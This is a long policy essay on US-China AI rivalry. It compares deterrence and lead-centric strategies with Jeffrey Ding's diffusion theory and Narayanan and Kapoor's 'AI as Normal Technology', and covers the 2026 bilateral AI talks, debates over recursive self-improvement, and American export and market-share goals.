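All these critics take seriously the idea that one country might be the only one with superintelligence. Supporters of the diffusion-centric framing would usually reject it. If followers copy new models within months, no country is the only one for long. If armies and industries need years to absorb a new technology, as the *Normal Technology* essay argues, a better model does not quickly become a superweapon. Arbel and Tokson's doubts about overcoming a nuclear deterrent also support this view. These arguments imply a smaller *L* in the inequality. If a rival's success would mean a loss of 10 instead of 100, the expected loss from doing nothing falls from 40 to 4, and sabotage is not worth even its direct cost.

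Delaney suggests that China may trust its ability to follow quickly, especially if it can keep stealing model weights, though a shortage of compute might prevent it from making full use of them. He also thinks that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Deterrence depends on such beliefs whether or not they are true. If Beijing wrongly holds the diffusion-centric view, it may threaten an American project too late, while a mistaken belief in the lead-centric view may lead it to risk a war over a project that did not pose the danger it feared.

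### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far chosen talks. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

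The American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to "AI".

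The channel resembles the communication that the MAIM proposal recommends, but its announced terms include no inspections and no limits on automated research. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the next round should settle a shared definition of major risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

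The next round was due in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and it is unclear whether it took place before December. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This goes further than the November 2024 accord, in which Xi and President Biden agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the US government tightened its chip restrictions.

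### Pressure for a mutual slowdown

None of this slows AI development. Amodei's plan for a slowdown would preserve the American lead, which gives China little reason to sign. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would instead have the United States offer to drop its threat of throttling in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. As in MAIM, the threat gives the rival a reason to accept limits. China would have to believe both that the United States would carry out the threat and that it would drop it after a deal.

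The AI talks began within the two countries' trade negotiations, so tariff disputes could also disrupt an AI agreement. Even if a threat succeeded, the country that made it would still have to check that its rival was complying. Delaney recommends research on verification under either strategy, deterrence or an American race to superintelligence, because it would give governments a way to enforce a slowdown if they later decided they needed one.

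## The historical case for spreading a technology over inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues that in past industrial revolutions, spreading a new technology through the whole economy mattered more than getting it first. Lead-centric strategists and advocates of deterrence, by contrast, both care most about which country gets a new technology first. Ding developed his theory in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). His later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), supplies much of the historical support for the diffusion-centric framing.

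Ding's question is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how new technology drove a country's rise, if it did, rather than trying to explain everything that made Britain or the United States powerful. He judges the result mainly by productivity, preferably total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In a 2025 ECIPE interview, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, Ding says that countries have historically achieved economic leadership first and then turned it into military and diplomatic influence.

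### Two theories of technological leadership

Ding thinks a country rises by getting ahead in the use of a general-purpose technology. He opposes the leading-sector theory, long standard among scholars of great powers. It holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the monopoly profits.

The theories differ on when a breakthrough should have its main effect. If leading sectors matter most, the effect should come soon after the breakthrough appears, while one country still has the new industry largely to itself. If diffusion matters most, it should come decades later, because every industry that uses the technology has to develop its own complementary inventions and change how it operates. The theories also differ on where growth should occur. Leading-sector theory predicts it in one or two industries, while Ding predicts it across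 many, including industries that invented nothing.

They therefore recommend different institutions. A government that believes in leading sectors will fund frontier research, train a small number of brilliant scientists and try to keep their inventions from leaking abroad. Ding recommends building what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a technology. An engineering discipline turns what a few pioneers know into standard methods that anyone can learn, so a cannery or a bicycle maker can adopt the technology without hiring a pioneer. Close links between universities and companies carry those methods into industry. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding adds that private companies tend to provide too little of this training because they fear workers will take their new skills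 to another firm.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise to cotton textiles. If so, growth should have surged soon after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, and most of it should have come from cotton. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's favorable review of the book, summarizes Ding's finding that British productivity and industrial output began their dramatic rise only decades after those inventions. Ding attributes the rise to the slow spread of iron machinery and factory methods through many industries.

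More people in Britain than in France had a working knowledge of applied mechanics and could install machines and keep them running. Many had learned these skills at mechanics' institutes and evening lectures rather than at universities. Britain had no great advantage in inventors, since France was also producing major breakthroughs.

Other historians stress Britain's cheap coal. Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, and Britain still pulled ahead. That shows cheap coal was not enough, though it may have helped.

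### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

Germany dominated the chemical industry, the most scientific industry of its day. German companies led the world in making and exporting synthetic dyes, and the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. Leading-sector theory would therefore predict German economic leadership, but the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity and Germany never did.

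Ding's explanation is interchangeable manufacture, in which machine tools make parts so uniform that any of them will fit. American companies used it to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. The land-grant universities, which were spread across the country, trained the mechanical engineers who applied it. Even in chemistry, the American contribution was to make knowledge easier to use. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other schools combined processes such as crystallization into a new discipline, chemical engineering, and its graduates used it in petroleum, food preservation and other industries.

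Electricity spread through American factories in the same period, and its history is the standard example of why the benefits of such a technology come late. The economic historian Paul David described this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

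The delay came mostly from the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. Later they used several motors, each driving a group of machines. The big gains came only when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and put them in lighter, single-story buildings. This usually required a new factory, but few owners would scrap a steam plant that still worked, and engineers and architects first had to learn how to design its replacement. Most of the work of electrifying factories came after Edison's invention, though it depended on it.

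The *Normal Technology* essay relies on the same history for its forecast about AI.

### Japan's challenge, from the 1960s to the 1990s

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the expected change of leadership never happened. By the 1980s, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, and many Americans expected it to. In Schneider's 2023 interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding recalls a late-1980s poll in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90 percent of American total factor productivity and then stalled.

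Ding finds that Japan was better at making information technology than at using it. American companies adopted computers faster and more widely, and the difference was especially important in services, where Japanese productivity was weak. He traces Japan's slower adoption to a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to centralize the curriculum and concentrated on a few elite departments, while immigration rules kept most foreign engineers out. American universities could design their own computer science courses, and the United States attracted programmers from all over the world.

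The political scientist David Kang disputes this explanation at length in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding. Kang argues that Japan never had enough people to match the American economy. He also blames Japanese governments for putting off reforms while the economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019.

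Ding answers that the challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. China's total output in 2025 was about 65 percent of America's, and the productivity gap was wider. These figures are a better reply to Kang's argument about population than to the one about politics. Ding himself told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy were among the reasons Japan stalled. A shortage of software engineers may explain why Japanese companies were slow to computerize, but it is hard to say how much of three decades of stagnation it explains.

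### Evidence from more countries

Because three cases are a small sample, Ding also ran a statistical test on a much wider group of countries than the great powers. He found that countries with more skill infrastructure in software engineering tended to have higher rates of computerization. This supports his claim that training leads to adoption, but only the great-power cases can test his final claim, that adoption leads to international leadership. Adoption could also partly drive training, since a country with more computers needs more programmers.

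Research on economic growth offers some independent support. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses a model to estimate how differences in the spread of technology affected incomes between 1820 and 2000. The income gap between Western and non-Western countries grew by a factor of 3.9 over that period. These differences alone would have widened it by a factor of 2.9, or about three quarters of the actual increase. However, this comparison is between rich and poor regions. Two leading powers that both have good universities and modern industries may differ much less.

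Ding told ECIPE that the evidence suggests diffusion matters more now that ideas cross borders so easily. He cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that leading companies in different countries were adopting new technology at more similar times, while the gap between those companies and the rest of their own economies had grown. If so, a country may get a new technology early and still be slow to use it widely.

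### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the theory to China in a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*. Its abstract, on Ding's *Research* page, concludes that China is far from a science and technology superpower. He compares China to the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its planned economy gave ordinary companies little reason to adopt new methods.

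To measure the deficit, Ding sorted indicators from international science and technology rankings into two groups. Innovation capacity included, for example, research spending by a country's top three companies, while diffusion capacity included the use of cloud computing and the strength of links between universities and companies. When he averaged each group, China ranked roughly 30 places lower in diffusion than in innovation. Ding told Schneider that people miss this because they notice what China has spread quickly, such as high-speed rail and food delivery apps, and overlook the slow adoption of computing in ordinary businesses.

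For AI, he counted the universities in each country with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 and China had 29. Ding set the bar low because he wanted to know how many universities could train an average AI engineer. In the 2023 interview, he gave much higher numbers, about 400 and 100. The totals depend on how one counts, but the American lead is large either way.

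A bigger weakness for his argument is that the measure records research publications, which is an odd way to find colleges that teach ordinary engineers, and that it does not count the students each one trains.

Kang draws a more favorable conclusion about China from a figure in Ding's own book, which attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity. If much of that productivity gain came from adopting methods already in use elsewhere, China was very good at diffusion for three decades. It may still struggle with computing and AI, where Ding finds the deficit, but the record makes a general weakness in diffusion harder to believe.

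Ding still held his view in October 2025, when he replied to Drezner and colleagues that the United States was well placed to win the race to diffuse AI. His indicators measure the conditions for adoption more than adoption itself. The United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's 2026 estimates of AI use, which is at least a reason to check his forecast against newer data.

Ding's argument leads him to a different worry about China than the usual one in Washington. He told The New Bazaar that a weak China might threaten American security more than a strong and stable one. He borrows the political scientist Michael Beckley's idea of a "peaking power", a country that becomes more aggressive because its long boom is slowing. Export controls could increase that danger if they held back China's whole economy. Ding would accept narrow restrictions but put more effort into training, including at community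 colleges, and keep the United States open to skilled immigrants.

### Hindsight and politics

The case studies are a less independent test of Ding's theory than they first appear, because cases that suggest a theory tend to fit it. Ding has said that he began with the historical cases, looking for lessons about AI, and that the evidence in them led him away from the standard theory.

He also had some freedom in choosing which technologies to follow. In interviews he names the steam engine, electricity and the computer as the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, but his account of Britain relies mainly on iron machinery, and his account of the United States relies mainly on interchangeable manufacture. Both choices are defensible, but a scholar who knows which country won can always look for the technology it used best.

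Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects on practical grounds that the theory is of little use to a government that can't tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Twenty years ago many officials would have picked nanotechnology. Ding replies that patents give early signs. For instance, inventors in a much wider range of fields cite machine learning patents than biotechnology patents. This is a fairly good answer for AI, but it does less to show that anyone could have identified the right technologies in 1780 or 1870.

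Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about skill infrastructure. They want Ding to say beforehand which institutions will work, rather than infer it from the countries that succeeded. Ding concedes that he can't specify their exact form, which has ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, but says their function has stayed the same. He suspects that decentralized systems do better because they respond faster when industry needs new skills.

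Drezner also complains that the book contains no politics. If the balance of power shifts decades after the decisions that caused it, elected leaders have little reason to make the right ones. Ding agrees that diffusion is hard to sell, because its benefits are spread over so many people that no lobby forms to demand them. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law, funded both semiconductor factories and technical education, but he says the factories got far more money and got it sooner. He replies that leaders can at least avoid harmful steps, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States, but he leaves the other political questions to politicians.

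### Military power

A theory about productivity explains military power only indirectly. Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to address this limitation in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses electricity as its main case. According to the abstract Ding gives, they argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, partly by making the civilian economy more productive, and give an advantage to armies that can draw on a strong industrial base.

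The historical case for spreading a technology over inventing it fits long rivalries between industrial powers, but it fits much less well when a single weapon changes the balance quickly, as nuclear weapons did. It also assumes the rivals have decades to compete. Schneider points out that a government that expects to lose the long contest can cut it short by starting a war, and Ding agrees. The history is therefore better evidence about which country will be richer in 2050 than about what a country could do with a six-month lead in finding software flaws.

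### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Steam engines and computers did not research their own successors, and no earlier technology could take over most kinds of work. Ding says this is the main objection he hears from people in national security, who expect AI to improve itself and give its owner the equivalent of a hundred million programmers.

He replied in 2024 that recursive self-improvement was a conjecture, and that even if it happened, people would still have to deploy the systems, monitor them and reorganize work around them. He dates the current era of AI to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and doubts that AI will have a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. But he does not claim to have refuted the other view. He wants policymakers to weigh his evidence from earlier technologies alongside what people who follow AI closely see in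 the laboratories. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research, which gives the other view some support.

Faster research does not by itself defeat Ding's theory. If hospitals and factories take 20 years to absorb a new model, a country that invents models twice as fast will mostly accumulate models it hasn't absorbed. AI that replaces labor is a greater problem for the theory, which depends on skilled engineers being scarce. A model that can connect itself to a company's records, write the software and train the staff would do the work of many of those engineers, and a country could then make up for weak universities by buying more compute. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion. Ding has partly conceded the point about skills, telling The New Bazaar that adopting AI agents may mainly require communicating with them well.

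Other causes of delay in David's account would remain. In 1900, an AI system could have drawn up plans for a better factory, but the owner would still have had a working steam engine, a building designed around it and no pressing reason to replace either.

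## AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a view similar to Ding's of what holds a country back, but they start from AI, whereas Ding worked forward from earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared, and people have treated the two as rivals since.

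Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the word to describe today's AI as a tool that people control, to predict that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future and take decades to transform the economy, and to argue that governments should treat it like other powerful technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, objects that the AI they foresee is hardly normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but say it would not have signaled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

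"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. The essay's argument therefore bears heavily on how fast AI capability becomes economic output, but very little on whether a short lead could be decisive in a war.

### The speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor follow AI through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and they find something that slows it down at every stage.

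"AI as Normal Technology" is least certain about invention. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and most of the field now relies on a single design, the transformer. The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If that applies to AI, the large number of papers may produce less progress than it suggests.

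Innovation slows when a product has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In other fields the obstacle is tacit knowledge, which staff have but have never written down. Privacy rules can also stop one hospital from sharing what it has learned with another, so developers may have to repeat the work in each industry or even each organization. New knowledge about people is even harder to get, because drug trials and tests of economic policies put their subjects at risk, and society limits how fast anyone can run them.

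Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate before hospitals used it, but in practice it was less accurate and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers. Complex models are hard to test under every condition they will face, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence before they allow their use.

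Diffusion is slowest because organizations have to change how they work, as factory owners did when they adopted electricity. Laws and professional rules may also have to change, which nobody can do alone. The 2025 guide cites air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

"AI as Normal Technology" also disputes that generative AI has spread unusually fast. A survey reported that 40 percent of American adults used it in 2024, compared with only 20 percent for personal computers three years after their release. But the comparison ignores how often people used either, and computers were expensive while chatbots are free to try.

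### Why a better model changes so little at first

If the delays come after a model's development, a better model does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at a large machine learning conference, uses software engineering to show why. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, connect it to customers' systems and take responsibility for it. AI has greatly sped up the coding, but coding was only about a third of the work.

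A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI does a share *s* of a job *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a third of the work is done ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.4 times faster. Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would go only 1.5 times faster. A model that only codes faster raises *k*, the speedup on coding, which soon makes almost no difference to the total. The overall speedup then depends mainly on *s*, the share of the work that AI can take over, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow slowly.

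Part of the reason is that reliability has lagged behind capability. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, might score 70 percent on a test because it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, and a company could then use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at every task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

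In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan assesses each stage differently: methods by benchmarks, applications by studies of how much a product helps its users, early adoption by surveys, and the later reorganization by economic indicators. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about methods.

In the keynote, Narayanan rejected the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence, because he thinks no particular milestone will unlock AI's economic benefits. In his view, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades if people did the work of fitting them into it. If so, a country several months behind at the frontier would have little to fear economically, provided it can still get good models.

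### Resilience over nonproliferation

"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and states can easily afford even an expensive training run. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch a growing number of data centers, and criminals would ignore licensing rules anyway. A government that insisted on nonproliferation would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh controls at home.

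"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would make societies more fragile, even if it could be enforced. With fewer companies allowed to build advanced models, more products would depend on each model, and one flaw could expose them all. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lack the access they need to study safety, and a society that had relied on keeping a capability secret would be unprepared when it leaked.

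Nonproliferation also concentrates power, because it reduces competition and moves decisions about AI from the people who use it toward a few developers and the governments that license them. For someone who fears superintelligence, this is an advantage, because a government can monitor a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people and organizations using AI for their own ends, and a small group with exclusive control of it would be especially able to do that.

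"AI as Normal Technology" recommends putting most defenses where an attack does its damage. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, but a mail filter can detect a suspicious message and a browser can block a fake website. Laboratories that make custom DNA can also screen orders, whether or not the customers used AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) restates the case for AI as normal technology in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had asked whether AI is normal. According to the reply, he accepts the economic argument but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because even developers do not know what a new model will be able to do. The reply concedes that an attacker does not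 have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Its optimism about misuse therefore cannot rest on slow diffusion, and depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that widely available cybersecurity tools have often helped defenders more than attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, but defenders have fuller access to their own systems and so have gained more from them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset this balance for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. This is a large exception, because attacks on those places would be among the most harmful.

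"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nuclear nonproliferation worked, as far as it did, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. But advanced chips are a bottleneck for a company training a frontier model, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat them like uranium. They are much less of a bottleneck for a criminal who downloads an open-weight model instead of training one.

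The 2025 essay listed export controls among nonproliferation policies, but in 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor call them a "modest intervention" that governments commonly use to keep a lead in innovation, and say reasonable people can disagree about how far they should go. They object to relying on export controls to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because the controls delay that by at most a few months. A government could therefore accept their entire argument for resilience and still restrict chip exports to slow a rival's companies.

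### Policies for either future

Because they expect the disagreement about superintelligence to last, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would do some good whoever is right. They put several groups of measures in this category:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the ability to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and international cooperation
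- preparing for specific harms, with early warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

Other measures would help only if AI is a normal technology: promoting competition, including by releasing open-weight models; making AI widely available for defense; and dividing oversight among several regulators. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases.

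"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the usual way of choosing between policies, which is to estimate the probability of each outcome and compare the expected losses. No past events resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to base estimates on, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The paper instead favors policies that do little harm if its assumptions are wrong. Its support for open models is one of its weaker recommendations by that standard.

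Resilience is also politically difficult because it needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. The 2026 essay admits that the US government is bad at this kind of work. It says there had not yet been concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which opponents of the normal-technology view also support.

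Diffusion needs government help for a similar reason. Companies invest too little in things that benefit everyone, such as training workers, digitizing records and opening public data. Clear rules can also encourage adoption. A 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce, and registered drones multiplied after the aviation regulator set rules for them in 2016. Crude regulation can hinder adoption, for example by treating all AI in insurance as high-risk, including software that only reads scanned forms. Governments should use AI themselves, but carefully. New York City released a chatbot whose advice to businesses included breaking the law, and failures like that reduce public trust in government. If governments wait too long, though, people will take their tax questions to private chatbots that have no public accountability.

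### Self-improvement and AI that adopts itself

Critics of Ding and critics of Narayanan and Kapoor both object that AI, unlike earlier technologies, may improve itself. Scott Alexander, replying for the *AI 2027* team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. He thinks the resulting models would make any calculation of AI's limits worthless.

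Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the model, so improving its own design would not overcome them. Narayanan's example is medicine, where trials can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait to see whether the patients got better. The argument is persuasive for drugs but much less so for software, cyberattacks and AI research, where a developer can run many of the tests on a computer.

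AI might also be able to do the same work outside the laboratory. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no task that AI could never learn, including managing other AIs, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train a model on the recordings. In the formula, *s* would then approach 1. If AI did 95 percent of a job ten times faster, the whole job would go about seven times faster.

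Narayanan's answer is partly that reliability and tacit knowledge will keep people involved for decades. It is also partly moral: he told his audience that a future in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved as intended, so societies should not allow it. That may well be right, but it is a choice rather than a built-in limit on how fast AI spreads, and people on the lead-centric side worry that a rival government could choose differently. The 2025 essay had played down this competitive pressure by noting that the harm from careless adoption falls mostly on the country responsible, which is why the nuclear arms race had no equivalent in nuclear power, but that comparison offers no reassurance about weapons.

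Slow average adoption can also hide fast adoption in a few sectors. An AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training, and intelligence agencies can adopt AI before slower sectors such as hospitals have reorganized around it. If national power depends on these fast sectors, the balance between countries could change long before economy-wide figures showed it. "AI as Normal Technology" allows for different speeds in different sectors but leaves out the military ones.

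In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including Helens, would like it to be true. That might explain why people read it, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. The essay's comparison with earlier technologies is a better target for criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume the comparison holds unless specific evidence counts against it, and the two sides disagree about who should have to produce that evidence.

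### Common ground with the AI 2027 authors

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and found hardly any. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organized the statement and wrote the first draft.

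All five agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at almost everything, and at lower cost. Before then, people will still do the parts of a job that aren't automated, and those parts will limit the whole, as in the formula. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, because building it would require long experience in the real world. The other three think it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

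Both sides also want independent audits and more expertise in government, and consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They agree that a company should not be able to automate its research and make rapid gains in secret. A country could therefore promote adoption and watch the frontier closely without first deciding which side is right.

One of their shared forecasts was that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and it already looks doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The forecast has not strictly failed, because a person took part and mathematics is not quite science, but few of the people who made it can have expected such a result.

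### Revisions in 2026

The proof also counts somewhat against a view Narayanan expressed in July, that AI might have shown creativity in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical puzzles, but was nowhere near the great human feats of connecting distant ideas. However, he distinguished tasks with answers that a computer can check from open-ended ones that require judgment, and he expected AI to keep improving at the first kind, which includes mathematical proofs. A proof also doesn't change how institutions such as hospitals are organized, so it doesn't affect the economic argument.

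Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some points about software while asking for better evidence. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. The two and their colleagues complained that Google had released neither the code nor the thousands of lines of instructions, so nobody could tell how much the agents had copied. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

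Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling his audience to take it seriously and calling it achievable in the laboratory, though he did not think it would automatically lead to superintelligence or put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a new research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement.

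Their first results are mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result fits Amodei's statement that AI is speeding up research but cannot yet do it alone.

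### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor do not count the release of an impressive model, or a disappointing one, as evidence either way, because they expect capabilities to keep improving. That makes the theory hard to test with the news that most people follow. But they have named, or implied, several observations that would count against them:

- **Strong AGI in use within about a decade.** The joint statement says this would mean that their view had failed or stopped being useful.
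- **Recursive self-improvement.** They say its arrival would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong.
- **Rapid adoption in high-stakes work.** In 2025 they knew of no examples, even where regulation was absent, and called the adoption rate a key measure to watch.
- **Superhuman forecasting or persuasion.** They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
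- **A lasting advantage for attackers.** Their objection to restricting AI's hacking abilities assumes that those abilities help defenders more.

Some of these are vague. Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, which is nothing new, or one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. Only something close to the second would count against the theory, and the two sides could argue for years about the cases in between.

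Another drawback of the first test is that a government would learn that the lead mattered too late to change its strategy, because strong AGI would already be at work in a rival's economy. Kapoor and colleagues hope to give earlier warning by repeating their research tests as models improve.

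## Competing to supply the rest of the world

In both framings, a country's power comes from within its borders, either from its AI companies or from the workplaces that use AI. Some officials in Washington instead think a country gains influence when others abroad build on its AI "stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications. They also call this diffusion, but use the word differently from Ding. If a Brazilian hospital runs an American model, they would count that as a gain for America, whereas Ding would count it as a gain for Brazil.

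### Market share as the measure of winning

In June 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told a conference that if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's compute in five years, "that means that we won" (MeriTalk, *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*). At an event in Pittsburgh, he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the AI market (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*). These are different targets, since a country could supply most of the world's chips but few of the models that run on them.

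The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole AI stack so that other countries would not turn to America's rivals. That September, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring market share by tokens, the fragments of text that models process. But tokens are hard to count when a company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines.

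Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that American companies should win foreign markets while China is still increasing its production of chips, because early customers attract later ones. This strategy could settle the rivalry through spheres of influence instead of war, and it does not require anyone to build superintelligence.

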